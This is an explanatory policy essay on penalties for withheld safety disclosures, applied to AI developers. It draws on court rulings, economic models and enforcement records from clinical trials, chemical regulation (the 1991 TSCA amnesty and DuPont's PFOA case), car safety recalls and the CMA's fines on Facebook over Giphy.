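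In 2024 another appeals court agreed with Gorsuch on that question in the case of Isac Schwarzbaum. It held that these penalties are fines and then examined them account by account. It upheld more than $12 million because it found half of an account's balance an acceptable penalty for this kind of violation. It struck out $300,000 that the IRS had charged on an account that never held $20,000. The IRS had charged $100,000 a year for three years on that account, under a rule that allowed $100,000 or half the balance, whichever was greater.

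### Why the penalties failed

The European tax and cash cases show how much the state's loss affects the rate that judges will accept:

| Case | Penalty | Loss to the state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chmielewski (2015) | 60% of undeclared cash | None at issue | Too high |
| Farkas (2017) | 50% of VAT due | None | Too high for this error |
| Zheng (2018) | Up to 200% of undeclared cash | None at issue | Too high |
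| Grupa Warzywna (2021) | 20% of excess refund | None | Rejected because officials could not adjust it |
| Belgian VAT fine (2023) | 20% of VAT due | Unpaid VAT | Allowed, subject to a national check |
| Hungarian customs fine (2023) | 50% of missing duty | Unpaid duty | Allowed |

None of these rulings required a loss before a penalty could be imposed, which fits the argument against requiring proof of harm. Loss did affect how large the penalty could be. A 50% penalty was lawful for missing customs duty but too high for Farkas's invoice.

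The rulings conflict on automatic rates. In 2015 the Court ruled that Hungarian border officials could ignore intention, but in 2021 it ruled that Polish tax officials must be able to adjust the penalty. The nature of the breach may explain the difference. Failures to declare cash resemble one another, whereas a wrong tax return can result from a misunderstanding or from fraud. Withholding safety information is more like filing a wrong tax return, since a missing report may be a clerical error or a cover-up. A legislature that sets a substantial fixed rate for withholding such information should therefore expect to lose in an EU court.

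A fixed penalty per violation can be disproportionate when nothing limits the total. Kliemt, an employment law firm, describes Austrian fines for missing work permits and payroll records, which had a fixed minimum for each worker and no overall maximum. Unpaid fines could lead to prison. EU judges found these penalties disproportionate for paperwork offences, even though a fine for one worker might have been reasonable.

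American courts are less consistent in how they treat the total penalty. In 2019 Colorado's supreme court considered an $841,200 penalty that had built up daily against a small company for going without workers' compensation insurance. It held that the Excessive Fines Clause protects companies, but that judges should compare each day's fine with that day's offence and not look at the total. A long delay can therefore produce a ruinous sum without breaching the clause.

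### The case for fixed rates

Like flat sums, fixed rates let firms know the penalty in advance and leave them little to appeal. An official can impose a fixed-rate penalty in minutes without investigating anyone's state of mind. The Court of Justice of the European Union recognised the value of this simplicity when it let Hungary disregard individual circumstances.

Fixed rates also treat firms equally. The European Commission has fined companies that misled it in merger reviews anywhere from about a twentieth to about half of the legal maximum. A fixed rate removes that uncertainty and leaves well-funded companies less to bargain over.

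Identical rates are fair only if the breaches are similar, and filing a form late is very different from hiding a dangerous test result for years. A fixed rate may also fail to remove discretion, because an official who cannot reduce a penalty can still decide not to impose it. The IRS eventually stopped collecting its flat penalty under section 6707A. A developer would learn little from a published rate that officials were unwilling to use.

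Guidelines can provide some of the predictability of a fixed rate without its rigidity. The CMA set out its calculation step by step, so Euro Car Parks could see how it had reached the figure and challenge each part of the calculation. Guidelines take longer to apply than a fixed rate, however, and firms will argue about which category applies.

### Small automatic fees under a discretionary ceiling

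A law could combine the two methods by charging a small automatic fee for lateness and letting officials set the fine for serious withholding, up to a ceiling. For example, a developer might owe €5,000 for each day a report is late, for at most 30 days. If it withheld information negligently or deliberately, the regulator could fine it up to 3% of turnover.

The fee works for reports with a known due date, such as quarterly summaries, because the regulator notices a missing one almost at once and the detection probability is close to 1. If it is 95%, then under the deterrence condition the maximum fee of €150,000 is enough to deter withholding when filing would cost the developer up to €2.85 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion that files ten days late would owe €50,000, compared with €600 million at a fixed 3% of turnover.

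The fee does almost nothing to make a developer disclose an alarming test result that nobody outside the company knows about. In the earlier example, where disclosing a secret would cost €100 million, the penalty had to be at least €400 million. Only the discretionary fine can reach that level, and officials would have to use at least two-thirds of its €600 million ceiling. If the developer expected them to impose only a twentieth of the ceiling, as with General Electric, it would withhold the result.

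A fee that stops growing on day 30 makes it easier to confess late. A manager who finds an unreported result on day 100 would owe the same fee as on day 30, and waiting longer would not increase it. The regulator would then set the larger fine, and could publish guidelines promising to keep it low for firms that come forward.

The court rulings suggest several limits on the fee. It should apply to each report, because a charge for every item of data could grow as it did in Spain. The law should specify this to avoid a dispute like Bittner's. The regulator should subtract the fee from any later fine for the same failure to report. Firms should have a quick way to contest the fee, for instance when the regulator's website failed. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would lose 7.5% of that to the maximum fee, so small firms need a lower daily rate.

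A company might also decide that a month's delay is worth the €150,000 fee. The regulator can prevent this by treating a deliberate delay as withholding, which allows the larger fine from the first day.

A cap on fines has to be high enough to leave officials a real choice. According to the Austrian Federal Competition Authority's summary of an EU ruling on buyers that use unfair practices against their suppliers, the judges said officials may lack the necessary discretion if several offences lead to one capped fine and the cap is far below what the buyer expected to gain. A penalty can therefore fail in EU law for being too small as well as too large, and a €1 million cap would be hard to defend for withheld information worth €100 million.

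### Who may impose the fine in the United States

American regulators also have to consider who may decide a penalty case. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of civil suits that common-law courts traditionally heard. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its in-house process. As the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, the Court's main reason was that civil penalties punish wrongdoing, which makes them a legal remedy. Securities fraud also resembles the fraud that common-law courts tried.

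Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling threatened more than 200 statutes under which agencies impose penalties. But the Court left an exception for "public rights", a loosely defined category that includes revenue collection and foreign commerce. Tax and customs penalties may fall within it.

Mobile phone companies soon used Jarkesy against the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms. The FCC had concluded that the companies failed to protect customers' location data, some of which had reached unauthorized people. It ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. Both paid and then sued, and the appeals courts disagreed about whether the FCC should have taken the cases to a jury.

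In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure 8–1. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the orders did not oblige anyone to pay. The FCC cannot seize assets, no interest builds up, and the agency may not hold an unpaid order against a company in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case again, to a jury if the company wants one. The SEC, by contrast, could take its penalties from a person's wages without a jury deciding the facts. Justice Thomas agreed about the Seventh Amendment but dissented because he would have refunded companies that had paid because they honestly believed they had to.

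Agencies can therefore keep penalties of this type, but the threat is weaker than it looks. A company may now ignore the order and wait to be sued, and the Justice Department may decide that other cases are more urgent. If it sued only half of the developers that refused to pay, the penalty needed to deter withholding would double, from $400 million to $800 million in the earlier example. Delay also helps the company, because at 5% interest, paying $57 million in five years costs the same as paying about $45 million today.

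The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could give agencies the power to sue without the Justice Department. Congress could also let companies choose between the agency's process and a jury trial, which would probably be a valid waiver of the jury right. An agency that needed quick answers might prefer the first option, because the agency would control which cases went to court.

Jarkesy may affect penalties for false reports more than penalties for missing ones. A penalty for a false report resembles one for fraud, so the agency probably needs a jury trial before it can collect. Failing to file a report has no obvious common-law equivalent, and the Court has applied the public-rights exception to new statutory duties of that sort. A small automatic late fee is therefore easier to defend than a large in-house fine for lying, but the Court has warned against stretching the exception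 and has not said whether it covers a missing safety report.

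## How firms avoid the penalty without disclosing

Even a penalty that survives in court can fail if firms find ways to withhold information without paying. The hardest tactic to counter is choosing not to gather the information. Most disclosure duties cover what a firm knows, so a developer that never runs a test has no result to withhold.

### Choosing not to test

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Customers in the model buy less of a product they think is risky. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests will publish a good result and withhold a bad one. It loses only a few sales by staying silent, because customers can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or hasn't tested. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm must publish bad results too, which makes testing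 less valuable to it, so fewer firms test.

The same thing can happen when a firm has a duty to tell a regulator. Suppose a developer could spend €2 million to test whether its model helps attackers break into power stations. It expects a 90% chance of a reassuring result, worth €8 million in extra sales, and a 10% chance of an alarming one, which would cost €150 million to disclose. A hidden result has a 20% chance of coming to light. For simplicity, the example assumes that a weakness nobody has tested for costs the developer nothing.

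With no penalty for silence, the developer would hide an alarming result, at an average cost of €30 million. The test adds €7.2 million in expected sales, but it costs €2 million to run and the risk of an alarming result costs another €3 million on average. The developer therefore gains €2.2 million on average and runs the test. With a penalty of €600 million, an alarming result costs €150 million whether the developer hides it or reports it. The test now loses €9.8 million on average, so the developer doesn't run it. In this example, the developer skips the test whenever the penalty is above €110 million. The regulator then learns nothing, and the developer loses the chance to fix any weakness the test would have found.

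Developers that already suspect a problem have the strongest reason not to test for it. If a developer's engineers put the chance of an alarming result at 30%, the expected loss from testing rises from €9.8 million to €41.4 million.

Economists disagree about how much this matters. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers should have to disclose, because the freedom to stay silent gives them too much reason to gather information. He thought buyers were different, since a company that had to tell a landowner about the oil under his field might never pay for a survey. AI developers are sellers, so this paper supports requiring them to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell later found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, since some of the extra tests under voluntary disclosure produce good news that customers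 can use. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners know more about their assets than buyers do even before investigating, as developers usually do.

These models leave out some reasons to test. A developer also tests to improve its product and to avoid ruinous accidents, and it would run many of those tests under any disclosure rule. The tests it might skip are those whose main use is to reveal a danger to outsiders.

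### A duty to test and its cost

Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, mandatory disclosure would be the better rule, because firms could no longer respond by testing less. In the example, a relatively small separate penalty for skipping the test would be enough, because a missing test report is easy to notice. If the regulator has a 95% chance of noticing, a penalty of about €10.3 million makes the developer test, and the €600 million penalty then makes it report what it finds. For the developer that already suspects a problem, the penalty for skipping the test would have to be about €44 million.

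However, the regulator has to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples from American product law. Bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and they need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic. An AI developer could likewise run every test on an official list and no others. Lists for AI would go out of date quickly as models gained new abilities.

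The law can instead hold firms liable for what they should have known, as the American rule on car defects does. Suppose the regulator in the example can fine a developer €600 million for a weakness that a reasonable firm would have found. There is a 10% chance that the weakness exists and, if it does, a 20% chance that it is discovered, so not testing costs the developer €12 million on average. Testing costs €9.8 million, so the developer tests. But if the regulator wins only half of these cases, not testing costs €6 million on average, and the developer again chooses not to test.

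A "should have known" rule requires a judge to decide, years later, which tests a careful developer would have run. A weakness looks obvious once somebody has exploited it, so judges may expect too much. Developers would then pay for tests of little value to protect themselves, and the cost would be hardest on small developers. A practical compromise is to require a short list of tests and apply "should have known" liability only to warning signs that the developer recorded but did not follow up.

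Making firms pay for all the harm they cause would also remove much of the problem. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers who know they will receive full compensation don't care how risky the product is, so the firm loses no sales by disclosing. The firm still wants to know the risk because its price has to cover the claims against it. This works only if the firm can pay, and few developers could after a catastrophe.

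### Penalising firms for what they uncover

A firm that does look for misconduct may face higher fines as a result. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) examines this problem in companies that are liable for their employees' misconduct. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates it with a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. The recordings deter some fraud, which reduces the firm's fines, but they also give the government evidence of the fraud that still happens, which increases them.

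In their numerical example, five employees break the law if the firm does not monitor them, and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each offence. If the firm monitors, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. With a fine of €10 million per offence, the firm expects to pay €10 million in fines if it does not monitor and €15 million, plus the cost of monitoring, if it does. Raising the fine to €100 million makes monitoring less attractive, because the expected fines rise to €100 million without monitoring and €150 million with it.

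The same calculation applies to a developer that monitors its AI agents. If every incident a developer finds leads to a report and a fine, one with poor monitoring pays less.

Arlen and Kraakman recommend making the penalty depend on whether the firm did its duty to monitor, investigate and report. If monitoring costs €1 million and a firm that fails to monitor faces a fine of €2 million per offence, doing nothing costs €2 million on average. A firm that monitors properly pays no fine, so it saves €1 million. Arlen and Kraakman would still fine a firm that has met its duties, because a company that escapes all liability has too little reason to prevent offences in other ways. Its fine would equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, and a firm that had not met its duties would pay more. This may answer the objection of Admati and colleagues that discounts for compliance programmes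 make misconduct cheaper, because the reduced fine still covers the full expected harm.

The weakness of this approach is that officials must judge whether the monitoring was good enough. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to be better at judging equipment, such as cameras and tape recorders, than human effort. An inspector can check whether a developer's monitors covered all of its training runs, but would find it much harder to establish whether staff took the alerts seriously.

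### Reclassifying the event or delaying the decision

A firm that knows about a problem can still decide that the law does not require a report. Hyundai, for example, did not regard its engine fault as a safety matter. Such a judgement may be honest, and is hard to disprove when the firm holds all the data. The narrower the legal definition of a reportable event, the easier it is for a firm to decide that a problem falls outside it.

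One countermeasure is to make firms log every event that comes near the threshold and let officials check a random sample, which the firm cannot predict. If a developer has logged 200 events as too minor to report and has wrongly classified ten of them, a sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the ten. A firm could still leave an event out of the log, so the law should treat a missing entry as withholding and require software to create entries automatically where it can.

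If the deadline runs from the day a firm determines that an event is reportable, the firm can also delay disclosure by postponing that determination, for example by commissioning another analysis or waiting for the next committee meeting. The legal limit of five working days doesn't restrict this delay, because it starts only once the determination is made. Ford recalled its cars four months after the camera fault had reached an internal committee.

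Lawmakers can start the reporting period earlier, at the first internal alert, and require two reports. A developer might send a one-paragraph notice within 72 hours of the alert and a full report a month later. The notice commits the firm to a date and wastes little effort if the alert turns out to be false. If the reporting period still starts only when the firm makes a determination, the law can limit how long the firm takes to make one.

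### Partial answers and buried facts

A firm can also submit an accurate document on time but leave out the important information. Facebook did this openly for a year after it bought Giphy, a supplier of animated GIFs.

British law lets companies complete a merger before the CMA has reviewed it. The CMA then usually orders them to keep the businesses separate until it decides, as it ordered Facebook to do in June 2020. According to the CMA's *Decision to impose a penalty on Facebook, Inc* (2021), Facebook had to send a statement every two weeks confirming that it was complying. The day after the order, Facebook asked the CMA to exempt large parts of its business but did not supply the information officials needed to consider the request. It then behaved as if the CMA had agreed. Between June 2020 and June 2021 it sent 27 statements, each with a letter from its outside lawyers listing what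 the statement left out.

Facebook challenged the CMA's position and lost before both the Competition Appeal Tribunal and the Court of Appeal, which called the company "entirely the author of its own misfortune". Facebook continued to limit its statements afterwards, and the CMA concluded that it could not know whether the excluded parts of the business had complied with the order. The CMA found it enough that Facebook had created a risk of damage to the investigation and had undermined the CMA's ability to monitor the company. As in the European merger cases, the regulator did not have to show actual damage.

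Facebook's chief compliance officers signed the statements, so requiring an executive's signature does not stop a company that has decided at a senior level to answer only part of the question. The regulator also has to prescribe the wording of the certificate. It can include a declaration that the answer covers the whole business, and treat any qualification as a missing report from the first day. The penalty would then have started in June 2020, and the CMA would not have spent a year warning Facebook.

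In the same case, Tenor, one of Facebook's two GIF suppliers, stopped working on Facebook Messenger for a time. Facebook had to tell the CMA but did not. The CMA found out four months later, when Facebook sent it a technical paper on the economics of the merger that mentioned the outage in passing. The CMA found a breach but imposed no separate fine, because it regarded the omission as a single, less serious example of the same conduct. With hindsight, the CMA would not have needed to act on the outage.

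A firm can mention a fact somewhere in a long document and later argue in its defence that the regulator had the information. A law can remove this defence by counting a fact as disclosed only when the firm reports it on the designated form. For large document requests, officials can also demand a short signed summary of anything in the files that meets the reporting threshold, because it is easier to punish a firm for a false summary than for a confusing archive.

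### Using lawyers to claim confidentiality

A firm can hire testers through its lawyers and then argue that the testers' report is part of confidential legal advice. Some lawmakers have deliberately created a similar protection. Arlen and Kraakman record that by the end of 1996 at least 18 US states had some form of privilege for companies' own environmental audits, which let companies keep the results out of legal proceedings.

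The argument for such a privilege follows from the broker example. A company that can keep its audits confidential has less to fear from carrying them out. But the authorities then can't use those audits as evidence. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that the state privileges did not give companies enough reason to monitor, investigate and report.

A disclosure law can protect legal advice without protecting test results. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. If the duty to disclose applies to the result itself, a developer must report that its model completed an attack, whoever commissioned the test, but can keep its lawyers' opinion on the consequences private. Officials can also require the firm to list the date, author and subject of each document it withholds, which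 would make a laboratory report easy to spot.

### Keeping the money elsewhere

When a penalty depends on turnover, a firm may try to ensure that the company owing the duty has very little turnover. Facebook used a separate company, Tabby Acquisition Sub, in its purchase of Giphy. The CMA imposed its penalty jointly on that company, Facebook's British subsidiary and the American parent. British law capped the fine at 5% of the worldwide turnover of the businesses that the penalised person owned or controlled. If the CMA had fined only the acquisition company, the cap might have been based only on the businesses that company owned or controlled. Including the parent brought in a turnover of £55.4 billion and raised the cap to about £2.8 billion.

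A law can count the turnover of the whole group and place the disclosure duty on the parent as well as the subsidiary that trains the model. It also needs a rule that keeps a company liable for the fine if it sells or separates its laboratory after a breach. These measures do not help against a developer with no revenue anywhere, so in that case the law needs to base the fine on something other than turnover.

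### Negotiating the fine down

A firm can still reduce what it pays after the regulator catches it. Of Hyundai's $140 million penalty, only $54 million was due to the government within 60 days. A developer that expected to pay the same share of a €600 million fine would plan for about €231 million. At a detection probability of 20%, disclosing a secret would then be worthwhile only if it cost the developer up to €58 million, compared with €150 million if the developer expected to pay the full fine.

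A firm often has more lawyers than the regulator and can make a long dispute expensive. Facebook told the CMA that the proposed £50 million fine was "entirely arbitrary", that it exceeded the fines in earlier cases, and that ordinary failures to answer information requests carried a maximum of £30,000 or £15,000 a day. The CMA rejected these arguments, replying that its earlier decisions did not bind it and that it could consider Facebook's size when deciding how large a fine would deter the company.

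A complete ban on negotiation would be a mistake, because negotiation can bring out information sooner. Regulators should instead publish a scale of penalty reductions that shrink as the case goes on, and give no reduction to a firm that has not yet handed over everything. They should also announce the amount due in cash separately from suspended sums and money the firm will spend on itself. Other firms could then estimate what withholding costs, and regulators would find it harder to present a small payment as a large one.

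### Paying the fine as a price

Some firms openly refuse to disclose information and pay the fine. In October 2021 the CMA fined Facebook £50 million for submitting incomplete statements and another £500,000 for twice changing its chief compliance officer without consent. The CMA said this was the first time a company had breached an order to hold an acquisition target separate by consciously refusing to report all the required information. The total was more than 100 times any previous penalty of this kind and over 20% of what Facebook had paid for Giphy, according to Skadden's *CMA Announces Fine for Breaching an Order To Hold Separate an Acquisition Target* (2021). But it was broadly similar to earlier fines as a share of global revenue.

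Facebook's main fine was 0.09% of its 2019 turnover, when the law allowed up to 5%, and its two fines together came to less than one day's operating profit. At £15,000 a day, the ordinary penalty for ignoring an information request for a full year would have cost it about £5.5 million, or less than three hours of that profit.

The CMA found no attempt to conceal the breach, so detection was almost certain. Facebook therefore had only to compare the fine with what it saved by not checking and certifying its whole global business. The CMA counted this saving as an advantage to Facebook but did not estimate it, so nobody outside the company can say whether the £50.5 million fine exceeded it. In February 2022 the CMA fined the company, by then renamed Meta, another £1.5 million for breaching the same order (*Decision to impose a penalty on Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2022). Between the two fines, it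 had ordered the company to sell Giphy.

People who argue that fines turn into prices often cite *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which reports a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay whenever parents came late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late, and they cancelled the fine at the start of week 17. The other four centres changed nothing.

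The average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published data, was as follows:

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, fine in force | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine cancelled | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall when it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents new information. Before it, parents did not know what the centre might do if they were often late, and they may have feared that it would exclude their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and cancelling it did not bring back the uncertainty.

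The experiment is limited evidence about large firms. The fine was less than the 15 to 20 shekels that a babysitter earned in an hour, and parents knew that the centre would always notice. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine has this effect, and they accept that a very large one would probably stop lateness. Guilt restrains a corporation with a legal department less than it restrains a parent, and the corporation has usually worked out the likely fine already.

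Later studies also suggest that fines can reduce lateness. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, presented the same situation to online survey participants and found that a fine reduced the lateness they expected. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents in January 2013. Late collections fell by almost 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town had also involved parents in designing the scheme and explained the trouble that lateness caused its staff. Because it did all this at once, the figures cannot show which part worked.

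A firm facing a small, final penalty knows the most it can lose by refusing to answer. A law can avoid this by stating that payment does not end the duty to answer, by raising the penalty for each further refusal, and by allowing an order to stop using the model. The regulator's position is strongest when the firm needs a decision from it. If a developer cannot release a model until its answers are complete, it loses a day of sales for each day it refuses, and officials do not have to calculate the loss. Facebook, by contrast, could wait because it had already completed its purchase of Giphy.

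### Reporting too much

Firms can also protect themselves by sending the regulator everything. Heavy penalties and unclear thresholds encourage even honest firms to do this, but a large number of reports can hide a serious one. The firm can then say that it reported the problem on time, even though the regulator may not read the report for months.

Developers can comply with the law and still leave the regulator knowing less by sending it more reports. If a regulator has enough staff to examine 50 reports a month and developers send 50, five of them serious, the staff can read them all. If developers send 1,000 a month, still with only five serious ones, and staff choose which 50 to read at random, they will find a serious one about once every four months.

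Regulators can reduce the volume of reports by collecting minor events in a single monthly log and reserving individual reports for serious ones. They can also make the developer, which knows which results worry it, rank its reports by urgency, perhaps with a limit of ten in the top category. If a developer puts a result at the bottom of the list and its internal messages show that the result alarmed staff, regulators can treat the ranking as a misleading answer. An honest mistake in ranking should carry a much smaller penalty, or developers will crowd the top category too. Quick advice on whether an event is reportable would help firms that are unsure.

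Charging a fee for each report would also cut the number sent, but it would deter some reports that firms were already reluctant to make.

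## What happened where such penalties were tried

Regulators in the United States have tried most of the designs described so far, including daily fines, capped fines, amnesties and prison. Their records show what firms handed over and what they paid when caught, but rarely how much information firms withheld. It is therefore easier to describe how a programme ran than to tell whether it deterred anyone.

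### Clinical trials: daily fines that never started

Since 2007 US law has required the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, even if the results are disappointing. The deadline is 12 months after the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the trial's main question. A 2016 rule let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fine sponsors that miss it. A sponsor can owe up to $10,000 for the breach itself. If it has still not complied 30 days after the FDA notifies it, it can owe up to another $10,000 a day. (Both sums rise with inflation.)

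Anyone can spot a breach, because the registry shows each trial's sponsor and completion date. In *How to Get All Trials Reported*, Goldacre (2015) argued for using such data to audit sponsors, and his group later built a website that lists overdue trials. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in The Lancet in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 41% had met the deadline and 64% had posted results, on time or late. Compliance had not improved since mid-2018, and the FDA had fined nobody.

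The daily fine cannot start until the FDA sends a notice, and the agency sent its first in April 2021, more than four years after the rule took effect. A sponsor that was three years late by then owed no daily fines. Although late sponsors were almost certain to be detected, their chance of being fined was close to zero, so the expected penalty was too.

*Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (2025) describes trials whose results are still delayed or withheld indefinitely. In February 2020, a federal court extended the duty to report results to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017, which enlarged the backlog but gave the FDA no new reason to act on it.

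Even so, sponsors eventually posted results for nearly two-thirds of the trials, under a rule that the FDA did not enforce. The share is much lower where the law hardly applies. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found in October 2020 that about 90% of the universities' overdue or completed trials had no summary results in the registry, and only four of those trials fell under the US law. A legal duty may therefore change behaviour without fines. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because British universities may post results on European registries instead, and the American group includes drug companies, which comply more often than universities.

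Many of the missing results were not secret. Of 1,091 trials at seven California universities, including some trials the law did not cover, 69% had led to a journal article but only 46% had summary results in the registry, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Researchers gain little from filling in a form compared with publishing an article. For breaches of this kind, a small automatic late fee would probably have worked better than a large daily fine that officials had to start themselves.

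### The chemical amnesty of 1991

Chemical companies can hide information much more easily than trial sponsors can, because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does not know which studies they have run. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to inform EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. Congress added the duty after evidence emerged that asbestos producers had kept quiet about the dangers of their product.

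By 1991 EPA had concluded from its enforcement cases that some companies were using their own assessments of the evidence to explain away serious results, such as tumours in laboratory animals. Companies replied that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law and that its penalties were so high they discouraged anyone from searching old files. The law allowed up to $25,000 for each day of a violation, so withholding a single study for a year could in theory cost about $9 million.

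EPA responded with a one-time amnesty, described in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that registered had to search its files and hand over every reportable study. It paid $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total, and EPA gave up all further claims over the late reporting of those studies. If a company decided that a study was not reportable and EPA later disagreed, the ordinary penalties applied. EPA also warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not register.

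The cap on penalties was important for the worst offenders. A company reached it with its 167th animal study, and further studies added nothing to the penalty, so the penalty gave it no reason to hold any back. EPA later removed another obstacle to disclosure. The original agreement treated each submitted study as a violation, but under the revised terms a company neither admitted nor denied having broken the law.

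*A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (Hathaway, Hayes and Rawson, 1994) reports that about 125 companies registered for the amnesty and submitted thousands of studies. This is good evidence that companies had left a large amount of information unreported and that a small, certain penalty could bring much of it out. It does not show how much remained unreported, or whether companies reported new studies any sooner afterwards. Some of the earlier failure to report also came from honest confusion. Participants asked so many questions about when to report environmental contamination that EPA withdrew that part of its guidance and postponed that part of the amnesty.

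EPA used a similar arrangement with the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, which paid $112,750 after a 1998 complaint and agreed to EPA's requirement that it audit its other sites. The settlement fixed a sum for each type of violation and capped the total for the audit at $600,000, which limited what the company could lose by searching thoroughly. According to *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, Hewlett-Packard paid the full $600,000 in 2001.

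### DuPont, which kept its data out of the amnesty

DuPont used a synthetic chemical called PFOA to make some Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it found the chemical in the blood of pregnant workers, at least one of whom had passed it to her fetus. It moved women out of the areas where they might be exposed but did not tell EPA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical’s Danger*. By 1991 DuPont knew that PFOA in local drinking water exceeded the level considered safe. EWG, an environmental campaign group, points out that DuPont did not submit these data under that year's amnesty.

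EPA learned in March 2001 that DuPont had withheld information, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing the company for local residents, sent the agency documents he had obtained in the case. EPA (2005) announced a settlement in which DuPont would pay $10.25 million, the agency's largest administrative penalty until then, and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Seven of the eight counts were for breaches of section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act. DuPont admitted no liability.

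The penalty was a record, but it was small compared with what the law allowed and what DuPont stood to lose by disclosing. At $25,000 a day, the penalty for withholding the 1981 blood results alone until 2001 could have been about $180 million. DuPont had also agreed to pay residents up to $342 million over the contamination. If that was its cost of disclosure, then with a $10.25 million penalty, disclosure would have been worthwhile only if the chance of discovery was above 97%. The true threshold was probably lower, because DuPont would have owed residents less if it had reported the results in 1981 and cleaned up.

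The case also shows why an amnesty can miss the most important secrets. In 1991 DuPont could have settled any penalty for the blood study for $15,000. But the amnesty covered only the penalty for late reporting, not lawsuits, lost sales or stricter rules, which for a profitable chemical made up nearly the whole cost of disclosure. EPA had postponed the part of the amnesty on environmental contamination, so some of the data may not have been covered, but the blood results concerned human health.

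The 2005 case led DuPont to disclose more. EPA discovered that the company had been applying the wrong criteria for reporting, and in 2006 DuPont handed over 176 studies of toxicity in rats. EPA judged that 57 of them should have been reported earlier. DuPont settled those violations for $3.3 million, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation. That is about $58,000 a study, almost ten times the $6,000 charged in the 1991 amnesty, so companies that came forward in time got a discount of about 90%. In the self-reporting model, a discount that large is appropriate when the probability of detection is about 10%.

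Rick Abraham, an environmental consultant who had worked with the steelworkers' union on PFOA, thought DuPont would learn only that getting caught "will cost you something — but not enough". EPA called the same enforcement a powerful deterrent. Neither had evidence about whether it deterred other companies.

Companies sometimes reported large risks without being asked. EPA first learned about PFOS, a related chemical in stain repellents, from section 8(e) notices in the late 1990s, and its American manufacturer then phased it out voluntarily. Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016), in *Toxic Substances*, count more than 20,000 such notices since 1977.

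### Capped fines in car safety

In May 2014 General Motors (GM) paid $35 million to NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, for reporting a faulty ignition switch too late. The switch could cut the engine while the car was moving and disable the airbags. GM employees had known about the fault for about ten years, and a fund GM later set up accepted claims for 124 deaths. The $35 million was the most the law allowed, and it equalled about two hours of GM's sales. In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit another $900 million, about 26 times as much, to settle criminal charges that included concealing the defect from NHTSA.

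Honda failed to send NHTSA 1,729 reports of death and injury claims between 2003 and 2014, and it also left out some warranty information. In January 2015 it paid $70 million, made up of two penalties of $35 million each, the maximum at the time. Congress tripled the maximum to $105 million later that year.

Some evidence suggests that carmakers reacted to the GM case. They recalled about 64 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, roughly twice the previous record. But GM accounted for a large part of those recalls, and the fine coincided with congressional hearings, lawsuits and months of news coverage, any of which could have led carmakers to recall more cars.

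The fines did not end late reporting. In August 2014 Hyundai paid $17.35 million for reporting a brake defect too late. Its dispute with NHTSA over the late engine recalls began the next year, and Ford's late camera recall came in 2020, under the higher maximum. These cases can't show how often fear of a fine led carmakers to report defects on time, since a timely report doesn't produce an enforcement case.

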